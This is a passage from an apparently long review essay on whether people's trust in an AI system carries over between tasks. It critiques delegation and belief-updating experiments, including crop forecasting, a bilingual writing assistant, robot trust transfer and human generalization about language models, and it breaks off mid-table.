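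The same problem affects another result that the researchers interpret as a partial reset. They measured the change from each participant's belief at the end of one task to their prior for the next. Compared with people starting grammar, this change was 7.36 points higher for people starting travel planning and 9.03 points higher for people starting visual questions. But people starting visual questions had just finished one of the two tasks on which the AI was less accurate, while people starting grammar had just finished one of the two on which it was more accurate. The results would look much the same if everyone drifted back toward their usual opinion of the AI.

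With previous belief held constant, priors for the three tasks differed by less than three points, and neither travel planning nor visual questions differed significantly from grammar. Participants seem to have started with roughly the same expectation of accuracy for every task. This was not a failure on their part, since they couldn't have known the scripted accuracies in advance, but such an expectation can easily be wrong when an AI's abilities are uneven.

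Biswas and colleagues did not separate the AI's accuracy from the type of task, but they could have done so by rotating the accuracy levels across tasks. Some participants would then have used an AI that was excellent at grammar and poor at visual questions, while everyone still experienced all three levels. Biswas and colleagues argue that the same person has to experience several levels of accuracy, and that shuffling the levels across participants, so that each person saw only one level per task, would have made carry-over impossible to measure. But each person saw only one level per task in their own experiment too, and rotating the levels would have kept the comparison they wanted.

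### Beliefs changed slowly within each task

Carried-over beliefs last longer when people learn slowly from results on the new task. To measure the speed of learning, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how much each person should revise their belief after a right or wrong answer, which depends on how firmly they hold it. Before each task, participants therefore said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

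Suppose someone starts at 60% and says they would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. The researchers model this person as if they had already seen a number of imaginary answers, n₀. One more answer separates the two hypothetical beliefs by 1/(n₀ + 1). Here the gap is 0.10, so n₀ is 9, and 60% of the nine imaginary answers, or 5.4, were right. If the first real answer is right, the belief should become 6.4/10 = 64%. If the next is wrong, it should fall to 6.4/11, or about 58%. In general, the step after answer number t is

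(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as this rule prescribes (slope 0.52, standard error 0.06). Because n₀ came from their own answers to hypothetical questions, they also adjusted only about half as much as those answers implied they would.

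This result is uncertain. Many hypothetical answers failed quality checks, for example by implying that a correct answer would lower the person's belief, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates. Looser rules gave similar slopes of 0.47 to 0.49 with up to 6,560 updates. But people's answers to hypothetical questions are imprecise even when they pass the checks, and random error in the calculated steps biases the slope toward zero. People may therefore learn at a rate closer to the Bayesian one than the slope suggests.

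If people do learn at about half speed, carried-over beliefs fade more slowly than they should. Someone with n₀ of 9 whose estimate of accuracy starts a task six points too high should be about three points too high after ten answers, because the starting belief then has a weight of 9/19. At half speed, they would still be more than four points too high. Both figures assume feedback after every answer, but a student with an itinerary won't get any until the trip.

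People may learn more slowly from an AI's record than from a human's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the record was a human's.

### Did the beliefs affect delegation?

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Each extra 10 points of perceived accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2. Participants who were more confident in themselves delegated less often. In a statistical model that included both measures, each extra 10 points of self-confidence reduced the odds of delegating by about 14%.

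Carry-over of the size estimated here would have only a small effect on delegation. If carried-over beliefs influence behaviour as much as other beliefs do, a prior 5.3 points higher multiplies the odds by about 1.1. Someone who would otherwise let the AI answer 25% of items would let it answer about 27%. The effect could matter more for a user who is close to the point where they would switch from doing a whole kind of task themselves to handing it over. (Experiments by the same group that measure delegation across tasks more directly are the subject of the next section.)

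### Mathematics and trivia

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested carry-over by making a simulated AI fail on only one kind of question. Participants saw 60 questions in a row, each with the AI's answer and stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The researchers used ChatGPT to invent questions with no real answer, because participants had looked up the answers to real ones. This left participants with little to go on except the AI's stated confidence and its record.

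The AI's confidence was normally higher when its answers were right. In the main experiment, it gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, then went back to normal. Participants who saw these errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that didn't, and their bets stayed low through the remaining 45 questions.

To test for carry-over, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics and trivia questions and made the AI confidently wrong only on mathematics for 31 participants and only on trivia for another 31. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. Both drops were statistically significant. The second drop was 56% as large as the first, using the same ratio as for faulty machines earlier.

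This is a much larger share than the accuracy results from the three-task experiment suggest. One reason may be that the two kinds of question differed in little except their label. The mathematics questions lacked a key piece of information, so neither the AI nor the participant could do any mathematics. Every question also came with the same sort of confidence score. Participants who are misled by that score on mathematics have good reason to doubt it on trivia, whatever they think of the AI's general knowledge.

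The bets measured how sure participants were of their own judgement about the AI's answers, which is slightly different from trust in the AI. A participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could say so and bet the full 10 cents. A lower bet therefore probably reflects lower trust in the AI's confidence scores more than a belief that its answers had got worse.

### What later studies add

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the most similar method. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on new ones, with a 50-cent reward for success. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. This confirms that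 observed errors reduce later use when money is at stake. But every task was drawing a diagram, so the experiment didn't test whether errors on one kind of task would also reduce use on an unrelated one.

Averages may also hide large differences in how people respond. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on cybersecurity, reports a small pilot in which one participant trusted the advice on antivirus software and firewalls but thought the advice on passwords was wrong. Another said that once their trust was "shattered" they did not trust the chatbot at all. Two people can't show how common either response is, but a slope of 0.3 could mean that everyone carries over 30% of what they learn, or that three people in ten carry over all of it and the rest none. Biswas and colleagues observed each participant changing tasks only twice, which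 is too few times to tell these possibilities apart.

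## Do errors on one task change whether people delegate another?

Carry-over in people's stated beliefs matters in practice only if it changes which tasks they delegate to an AI. The three-task experiment did not directly compare people whose AI did well on another task with people whose AI did badly on it. An earlier experiment from the same research group made that comparison using a forecasting tool. The group also studied a writing assistant in two languages, varying which language people used first.

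### What choice independence requires

Suppose an accountant lets an assistant write spreadsheet formulas because it gets them right more often than she does. She then finds that it recommends restaurants that have closed. If she goes back to writing her own formulas because of this, even though the assistant is still better at them, she violates choice independence, the condition that delegating task A does not depend on how well the AI does an unrelated task B.

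Choice independence comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. If someone prefers gamble X to gamble Y, they should also prefer a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% leads to the same third gamble, Z, in both cases. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied this to delegation. The user's own answer and the AI's answer are X and Y, and the unrelated task is Z.

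The analogy is imperfect because expected utility theory assumes that people already know the odds of X and Y, so Z can't teach them anything about those odds. The accountant doesn't know exactly how accurate the assistant's formulas are, and the closed restaurants may be a sign that it is careless in general. Violating choice independence is therefore a mistake only when performance on B is no evidence about performance on A, a condition that Erlei and colleagues also state. In practice, B also adds almost no information once the user has seen enough of the AI's work on A.

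### Two crops and one forecaster

Erlei and colleagues asked 611 people in the United States and Britain to play a farmer with two fictional crops. Participants used the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed to predict how much water each crop needed. They had a rule of thumb for the easy crop, to ignore the temperature and look mainly at the wind, but had to find the pattern for the hard crop themselves.

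An AI system predicted outcomes for both crops from the same three numbers. Participants studied its errors in 20 example rounds, then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In the ten rounds played for money, they made their own predictions and then decided, separately for each crop, whether to use the AI's prediction instead. They could not see the AI's prediction before deciding, so this was delegation in the narrow sense.

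The AI was either as accurate as possible on both crops, wrong only on the hard one, or wrong only on the easy one. The crops' water needs also included random noise, which was either small in every round or large in a fifth of rounds and absent from the rest. Combining the three AI versions with the two kinds of noise made six conditions of about 100 people each.

At its best, the AI missed by about 2.5 units on average. Participants missed by 8 to 9 on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one, so almost all of them would have done better by delegating. When the AI was wrong, it missed by about 14 on the easy crop and 17 on the hard one, and most participants would have done better alone.

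In the table, the figure before each arrow is for people whose AI was good at both crops, and the figure after it is for people whose AI was wrong on one. Figures marked "about" combine the rates that Erlei and colleagues give for participants who were more accurate than the AI and for those who were less accurate.

| AI wrong on | Noise | Delegation of that crop | Delegation of the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
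| Hard crop | Small, constant | 78% → about 37% | 46% → 35% |
| Hard crop | Large, rare | 71% → about 32% | 52% → 41% |
| Easy crop | Small, constant | 46% → about 28% | 78% → 73% |
| Easy crop | Large, rare | 52% → about 20% | 71% → 82% |

With either kind of noise, people delegated the easy crop 11 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong on the hard one, even though the AI was just as good at the easy one. This drop, shown in the last column, would be zero under choice independence. It was a little over a quarter as large as the drop for the hard crop.

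Errors on the easy crop had no consistent effect on delegation of the hard one. Delegation fell by 5 points with constant noise (not statistically significant, p = 0.22) and rose by 11 points with rare noise (p = 0.015).

### How strong is the evidence?

The two drops in easy-crop delegation probably reflect a real effect. They came from separate groups of people, and combining them gives a drop of 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 18 and a p-value of about 0.003. Neither drop is strong evidence on its own. Their p-values were 0.034 and 0.038, and because the experiment had four such comparisons, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

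The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's main statistical model estimates the drops at about 8 and 6 points, rather than 11. The smaller drop is statistically significant only when the model also accounts for participants' comfort with numbers and attitude to risk.

Combining the results in the same way for the hard crop gives a rise of about 2 points (interval −4 to 8). The results for the two kinds of noise differ by more than chance would easily explain, so the noise or the AI's errors may have mattered. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers changed both together. With constant noise, the faulty AI made a very large error in half the rounds, while with rare noise it made a moderate error in every round. These results are not enough to conclude that an AI's failures at easy tasks make people more willing to delegate hard ones.

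### Were people wrong to delegate less?

The same AI predicted the same kind of quantity for both crops, so the two tasks were not obviously unrelated. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been judging how well it predicted irrigation in general. If an AI is badly wrong about one crop, that is some reason to doubt its predictions for the other.

However, participants had also seen 30 rounds of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, with none of the 30-unit errors they had seen on the hard one. They could therefore be 95% confident that such errors would occur less than about 10% of the time on the easy crop. Even at 10%, these errors would add only 3 units to the AI's average error, bringing it to 5.5, compared with 8 or more for the participants. So delegating the easy crop less was a mistake for most of them.

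Some participants seem to have known how good the AI was at the easy crop and still used it less. Errors on the hard crop lowered people's confidence in the AI's easy-crop predictions and their estimates of its accuracy when noise was constant, but did not significantly change either when noise was rare. Carried-over beliefs about accuracy could therefore explain the drop in use with constant noise but perhaps not with rare noise, although groups of 100 could be too small to detect a modest change in belief.

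The mistake also cost participants little. Each unit of error cost about 7 pence, and the AI was about 6 units more accurate than the average person on the easy crop, so delegating that crop 11 percentage points less often would cost about 5 pence per paid prediction. General reluctance to delegate cost about four times as much as carry-over. Even when the AI was excellent at both crops, people kept about half of the easy predictions for themselves, which cost them at least 20 pence per paid prediction by the same calculation.

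### Self-confidence and contrast

Self-confidence may explain why errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy one. Participants had a useful rule for the easy crop, and 40% had a fair amount or a lot of confidence in their own predictions for it, compared with 13% for the hard crop. People who see little difference between their own ability and the AI's may stop delegating after a small loss of trust, while those who have no idea how to predict the hard crop will probably delegate it anyway.

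That explains a weaker effect on the hard crop but not a rise, which might come from contrast. With rare noise, the AI predicted the hard crop exactly in 80% of rounds but got the easy crop wrong every time, so its hard-crop predictions may have looked especially good by comparison. Participants in this condition were more confident in those predictions than people whose AI was good at both crops, even though they rated the AI as less trustworthy overall. Trust in the reliable rooms rose similarly in the experiment with the household voice assistant.

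Contrast can't be the whole explanation either. When the AI was wrong on the hard crop with rare noise, it was exactly right about the easy crop in 80% of rounds, yet people delegated the easy crop less. Perhaps contrast raises delegation only when people have little confidence in themselves. Erlei and colleagues did not expect the rise in delegation, so any explanation is a conjecture until someone tests it on new participants.

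### One writing assistant, two languages

A forecasting tool that shows its exact error after every round is very different from a chatbot. *Mind the Gap!*, by the same three researchers as the three-task experiment, tested choice independence with a language model and a more ordinary task. They recruited 32 bilingual people whose jobs involve writing, such as teachers, journalists and translators. Each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with bonuses for the most persuasive. Half wrote the English one first, and both groups had equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers.

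The writing assistant used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now outdated model. The assistant's most popular feature drafted new text on request. On the first turn of a benchmark, the model followed 43% of instructions in Spanish, compared with 75% in English, though it was about equally good at paraphrasing in both languages. The researchers expected people who started with the weaker Spanish assistant to use the English one less.

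The results fit that expectation. The 16 people who wrote in English first used the drafting feature 28 times for their English advertisements, while the 16 who wrote in Spanish first used it ten times for theirs (p = 0.04). The English-first group's English advertisements were also 14.7% more similar to the AI's text than the Spanish-first group's. In Spanish, people who had used the English assistant first requested more drafts than people who started in Spanish (p = 0.017), but the two groups' similarity to the AI's text differed by only 1%.

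If these p-values come from ordinary comparisons of two groups of 16, the difference in English has a d of about 0.8, which is large. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The two groups differed by only 18 drafts in total, and a few enthusiastic users could account for most of that difference.

The English-first group also used the drafting feature more in both languages. This could be because people carried over a good or bad first impression, or because the group happened to include more people who like drafting with AI. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely in a big sample, but not with 16 people per group. People used the feature more for Spanish when Spanish came second, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that people use the assistant less for their second advertisement because they are tired or already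 have ideas.

The researchers varied the order of the languages but not the quality of the assistant's output. Its Spanish was always weaker than its English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor output from the effect of starting in Spanish. A better test would have everyone use the assistant in Spanish first and then in English, with good Spanish output for half of them and poor Spanish output for the rest. If the people who got poor Spanish output then used the English assistant less than the others did, that output would be the likely reason.

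Using the English assistant less may also have been rational. The same model wrote in both languages, and a model that ignores instructions in Spanish may well do so in English. A short tutorial encouraged the writers to try each feature in English before starting their English advertisements, but that is much weaker evidence than 30 rounds of exact errors.

### Did using the assistant less do any harm?

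To find out whether the difference in use affected the results, the researchers had 720 other people each read one text and then divide £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations averaged £0.72 and did not differ between the English advertisements from the two groups of writers, or between the Spanish ones.

This is weak evidence that carry-over is harmless. Donations varied little across all the texts, including advertisements written entirely by AI and the charity's own mission statement. If the wording hardly affects donations, writers lose little by using the assistant too much or too little. Each text or set of advertisements also had only 80 readers, and comparing two groups of that size often misses differences smaller than about d = 0.4. In a task where the assistant's help clearly improves the result, such as fixing a program that doesn't run, avoiding the assistant could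 do much more harm.

### Has anyone else tested this?

The two experiments used very different tasks, and both found that people used an AI less after it had done worse elsewhere. But Erlei and Gadiraju worked on both, and both recruited people through the online platform Prolific. Erlei and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published their data, which makes selective reporting less of a worry but doesn't protect against assumptions the researchers share, such as treating choice independence as the standard of rational behaviour.

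As of December 2026, no other team appears to have repeated either experiment. The nearest independent test is probably a 2024 experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, which *Mind the Gap!* summarizes. People classified both familiar and unfamiliar things, and their trust in the AI on the unfamiliar ones depended on how well it had done on the familiar ones. This supports carry-over of trust, but people who can't judge an AI's answers on an unfamiliar task have good reason to consider its record on other tasks.

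The betting results on mathematics and trivia, also from a separate team, suggest the same conclusion, but those participants could already see the AI's answers and were not deciding whether to delegate a task.

Another independent study, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), examined whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly makes people avoid others. According to Biswas and colleagues, seeing the poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms, partly because they lost faith in how well people and AI work together. If distrust can spread between systems, it could presumably spread between tasks within one system, but the experiment doesn't show that.

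In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students rated their trust in a general-purpose agent at an average of 3.10 for drafting an email and between 3.85 and 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The study concludes that people calibrate their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. But people can trust an agent differently on each task and still trust it less on all of them after one failure. In the crop experiment, people delegated the two crops at very different rates, and errors on one still affected delegation of the other.

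A more convincing test would have people use one chatbot for two clearly different jobs, such as correcting code and planning meals. Researchers would keep the quality of its code corrections the same for everyone and vary only the quality of its meal plans. Participants would then choose whether to give it the next piece of code before seeing its correction. Researchers could also vary how many of its code corrections participants had already seen, because a rational user should react less to bad meal plans after seeing more of its work on code.

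Such a test would need more people than the earlier ones had. If delegation varies as much between people as it did in the crop experiment, researchers would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point drop. If the true drop is closer to 7 points, as the adjusted estimates suggest, they would need about 440 per group. With 100 per group, they would miss a 7-point drop almost three times out of four.

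## Which tasks does trust spread to?

A student who finds that an assistant corrects grammar well might trust it more with writing style, slightly more with a cover letter, and no more than before with a tax return. To test for this pattern, researchers have to measure how much people trust the assistant with several tasks, some similar to the one they have just seen it do and some not.

### A household robot and a self-driving car

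In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Soh, Xie and colleagues used 32 people and two robots to study how trust transfers between tasks. One was a real household robot with an arm, in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. The other was a simulated self-driving car, which people watched from the driver's seat through a virtual-reality headset. The household robot's twelve tasks involved either handling objects or moving around the room. The car's twelve tasks involved either parking or driving through merges, junctions and roundabouts.

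Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. After watching it succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, they rated the same three again.

People's trust changed more for tasks in the category they had just watched than for tasks in the other category. The difference was large for the household robot (t(31) = 6.25, d ≈ 1.1) and medium for the car (t(30) = 3.46, d ≈ 0.6). One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle said she trusted it with a can of crisps because the bottle and the can had similar shapes.

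Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed for tasks in the other category, and conclude that some trust carries over even between categories. The evidence for this is weaker, because they recorded the size of each change but not its direction. If someone rates a task 5 and later, for no particular reason, rates it 4 or 6, either answer counts as a change of one point, so random wavering alone would produce an average change above zero. The study had no control group that gave both ratings without watching the robot, so we can't tell how much of the change was random. The comparison between categories is more reliable, since people probably waver about equally on both.

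Sorting the tasks into categories just beforehand may have encouraged people to treat the categories separately. Chatbot users don't normally sort tasks before asking a question, so their trust might spread more widely.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot to do tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it to do tasks in the other category. The questionnaire therefore mostly measured trust in the robot to do the kind of task people had just seen.

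### Trust as a function of the task

Earlier models often represented a person's trust in a robot as a single score. Soh and colleagues instead treat trust as a function that takes a task and returns a number between 0 and 1. Each task is a point in a space where similar tasks are close together.

In the simplest version, a success raises an underlying score for the task that the person watched. It also raises the score for every other task by a fraction of that amount,

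k = exp(−d²),

where d is the distance between the two tasks. At a distance of 0.5, the other task gets 78% of the increase. At 1 it gets 37%, and at 2 less than 2%. A failure lowers the scores in the same proportions. The model then converts each score into a level of trust.

The fraction k depends on how similar two tasks are, as in Gans's account of how users learn, and plays the same role as the correlation r in the earlier benchmark. This simple model can't explain a contrast effect like the one that may have raised trust in the reliable rooms in the voice-assistant experiment, because a single failure on one task can never raise the score for another.

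The researchers placed tasks in the space based on the words in their descriptions. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and the model learned from participants' ratings which differences mattered for trust. For someone who had seen the robot avoid obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon, one version predicted a trust of 0.86 that the robot could go to the table and 0.61 that it could pick up a banana. It also predicted a trust of 0.83 that the robot could navigate to the moon, a mistake that can happen because tasks described in similar words aren't always similar.

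Soh and colleagues tested the models by training them on most of the participants and predicting the ratings of the rest. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model of trust | Household robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| One level that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| One score that changes with results | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| Function of the task, with equal starting trust in every task | 0.175 | 0.208 |
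| Function of the task, with different starting trust | 0.161 | 0.176 |

The researchers conclude that predicting trust well requires a model of how it transfers between tasks. But letting trust spread between similar tasks, the main change from the second row to the third, barely reduced the error. Most of the improvement came from letting the model assign people more initial trust in some tasks than in others. Similarity helped a little more when the model predicted trust in a task it had not seen in training, reducing the error by 0.021 for the household robot and 0.015 for the car, though the training data still included very similar tasks. Data from 32 people who each watched two tasks per robot are not enough to determine how quickly trust falls as tasks become less similar.

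### From one answer to another

People ask chatbots about far more than a dozen household or driving tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one chatbot answer to another. They call the rule people follow the "human generalization function". It takes a question someone has seen an AI answer, and whether the answer was right, and returns how likely that person thinks the AI is to answer another question correctly.

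In one survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot, most pairs changed no beliefs, so they trained a text model to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs and showed people more of those over seven rounds. This gave them more changes to study, but the full dataset therefore overstates how often beliefs change.

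They then tested how well a computer could predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Their best predictor was BERT, a small and now old language model that they trained on the survey. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it had an 81% chance of scoring the first higher. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

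The simplest baseline, which used only whether the first answer was right, had an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. As with the robots, people generalize more readily within a kind of task, but the wording of the questions shows further connections. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic.

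People may also group questions by how they imagine a computer answers them. One respondent expected the model to do badly on a second question because "both questions can be answered through searching online". A question about history and one about tax law could seem similar by that standard.

The AUC of 0.81 probably overstates how predictable people are in general. Of the 492 pairs in the final test, about two thirds came from the 1% that the text model had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it had rated least likely. These extremes should be easier to tell apart than ordinary pairs. The ratings also came from an earlier version of BERT, which may have given BERT an advantage over the other predictors.

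### Do wrong answers matter more?

Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a belief change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because BERT learned from pairs chosen to change beliefs. But Vafa and colleagues saw the same difference between right and wrong answers in the survey data.

Someone who expects an assistant to be right 60% of the time is off by 60 points when an answer is wrong and by 40 when it is right. A wrong answer should therefore change their belief more, so a larger reaction to errors isn't necessarily an overreaction.

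Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their three-task experiment in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that people were more likely to change their stated belief when the result was further from what they had expected. Even after the researchers accounted for this surprise, people were slightly less likely to change their belief after a right answer than after a wrong one. Surprise may explain much of the difference between the effects of right and wrong answers, though perhaps not all. The analysis concerns results within a single task, so it only indirectly supports surprise as an explanation for carry-over.

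### How a better model can do worse

If people choose which questions to give a model, its performance depends on their beliefs about what it can do as well as on its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can't do anything else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The stronger model is therefore at least as good as the weaker one on every question.

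Suppose a user has 300 mathematics questions, 100 of each of three kinds. They correctly conclude that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, so they give it only the 100 arithmetic questions. They see the stronger model handle arithmetic and some calculus, assume it can do all of mathematics, and give it all 300 questions.

| | Questions handed over | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
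| Weaker model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The stronger model is less accurate on the questions the user gives it, but it answers 100 more questions correctly. Whether the user is worse off with it depends on how many of the calculus questions they can answer themselves. If they can answer half, they get 200 right with either model. If they can answer 80%, they get 100 + 160 = 260 right with the weaker model and only 200 with the stronger one. In that case, the stronger model would be better if they knew its limits, because they could do the single-variable calculus themselves and get 280 right.

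Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, provided the stronger model gets some question wrong and the weaker one gets some question right. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person who gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show that reversals are common.

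### The high-stakes comparison

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight language models, including GPT-4, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. They gave each model a score for how well those beliefs matched its results. If b is the believed chance that the model will answer a question correctly, the question earns

- b points if the model gets it right
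- α(1 − b) points if the model gets it wrong.

The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Someone with an α of 1 uses the model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, and someone with an α of 99 requires 99% confidence. The researchers divide the total by the largest possible total, so every score is between 0 and 1.

| Confidence required | Alpaca 7B | GPT-4 |
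|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the highest score of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but the lowest at 99%. Alpaca, one of the four smallest models, has the highest score at 99%. Vafa and colleagues infer that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The gap is very small, though. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. A score of 0.379 means people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca.

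A gap of 0.013 could also be due to chance. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions. If GPT-4 got 150 of its questions wrong, and beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 15 points, its score alone would have a standard error of about 0.012.

The score is also a poor guide to how often a model is wrong, because it measures misplaced confidence per error. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, GPT-4 would mislead people far less often, even if they had slightly more misplaced confidence in each of its wrong answers. Someone who really required 99% confidence would not use either model for a question they thought it had a 62% chance of answering correctly.

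These results are only weak evidence that better models are worse in high-stakes use, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. This comparison isn't needed to support the more general point that a model's usefulness depends on whether people can tell where it will succeed.

### Why does one answer change so little?

People's beliefs did not change for most random pairs in the survey, but people in the three-task experiment seemed to carry beliefs between unrelated tasks. These findings are compatible, partly because people saw one answer in the survey and ten per task in the experiment.

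The user in the earlier example expects 70% accuracy, with a spread of 10 points, and thinks the correlation between tasks A and B is 0.3. One right answer on A should raise their estimate for B by about 0.4 points, and one wrong answer should lower it by about one point. Few people would report such small changes. In the three-task experiment, a difference of six right answers out of ten produced a 5.3-point shift, which is also less than one point per answer.

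Even within one task, people usually don't change their stated belief after a single result. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that stated belief stayed exactly the same from one answer to the next 67.3% of the time. Some people may have learned nothing from those answers, while others may have changed their minds too little to move the slider, but the data don't distinguish between these cases.

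This also changes how to interpret the earlier finding that people learn at about half the Bayesian rate. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at beliefs that had changed, the slope rose from 0.49 to 0.95, close to the Bayesian value of 1. The overall slope therefore combines many unchanged reports with a smaller number of substantial changes, rather than reflecting a steady half-sized response to every answer. The 0.95 slope doesn't show that people learn at nearly the right speed, because it leaves out every occasion when they should have changed their belief but did not.

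In the robot study, watching just two tasks changed trust noticeably, probably because participants had little idea beforehand of what the robots could do. If a user's spread were 30 points instead of 10, they should give two results a weight of about 46% instead of 9%. People who already use chatbots every day have less reason to change their minds after one or two answers.

The system's identity may matter too. The three-task experiment used one AI assistant throughout, while the survey asked about a hypothetical, unnamed language model. People have less reason to form a lasting impression of a system they may never meet again. But an unnamed model could be very good or very bad, so people should learn more about it from a single answer than they would about a familiar model. It's therefore unclear in which direction this difference affects the results. The registered plan for *Human learning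 about AI performance* uses a specific system, ChatGPT, and measures beliefs before and after people see one result, but a fair test would show two groups the same answers and name the system for only one of them.

Finally, the survey measures how much each person's belief changes, while the main analysis of the three-task experiment partly compares different people. Lasting optimism can therefore inflate the slope in the experiment, but it doesn't count as a change in the survey. This is one reason to expect less carry-over in the survey.

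### Are people's generalizations accurate?

People may consistently group the same questions together and still be wrong about which ones the AI can answer. In some cases in the survey, a model correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, and people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used chemistry and logic questions to compare how people generalize about other people and about AI. Respondents knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which. When they were more confident that whoever had answered would get another question right, people were more often right. For AI, the relationship was less clear. The test used only two kinds of question and 15 people's answers, but it suggests that we judge which abilities go together better in people than in language models.

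Expertise may not help people much in predicting how well a model will do on a task. In a pilot for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students who specialized in machine learning and language processing each predicted 20 accuracy scores from descriptions of the tasks. The correlation between their predictions and the real scores was 0.40, so they had some idea of which tasks would go well. But their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 21.7 for a baseline that always predicted the mean score.

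This pilot doesn't directly update the 2024 survey because it tested predictions from descriptions, not what people infer after seeing an AI's answers. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time because people's generalizations may change as they learn what language models can do. They also suggest showing people several answers instead of one, which would make the results easier to compare with the three-task experiment.

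## Do people expect AI to struggle where humans struggle?

People seem to be better at judging which abilities go together in other people than in language models. One reason could be that they judge both by what humans find difficult. Someone who can't add fractions probably can't solve quadratic equations either, because almost everyone finds fractions easier. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people reason about AI in the same way, and calls this human projection. If the tasks an AI gets wrong aren't the ones humans find hard, people who reason like this will lose too much trust when it fails at something easy for humans and gain too much when it succeeds at something hard for them.

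### What an easy mistake signals

Their model makes two assumptions about how people think. The first is that people see an AI as having a single level of ability within a field, such as mathematics. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every task, and greater difficulty lowers it for everyone. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard. The formulas examiners use to score school tests work in much the same way.

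The second assumption is that people judge how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for humans:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. It is higher for people who have only a vague idea of which tasks are hard for AI, because they have little other information to rely on.

In an invented example, a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. The table shows what the user should conclude from a single answer.

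| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected accuracy on other hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
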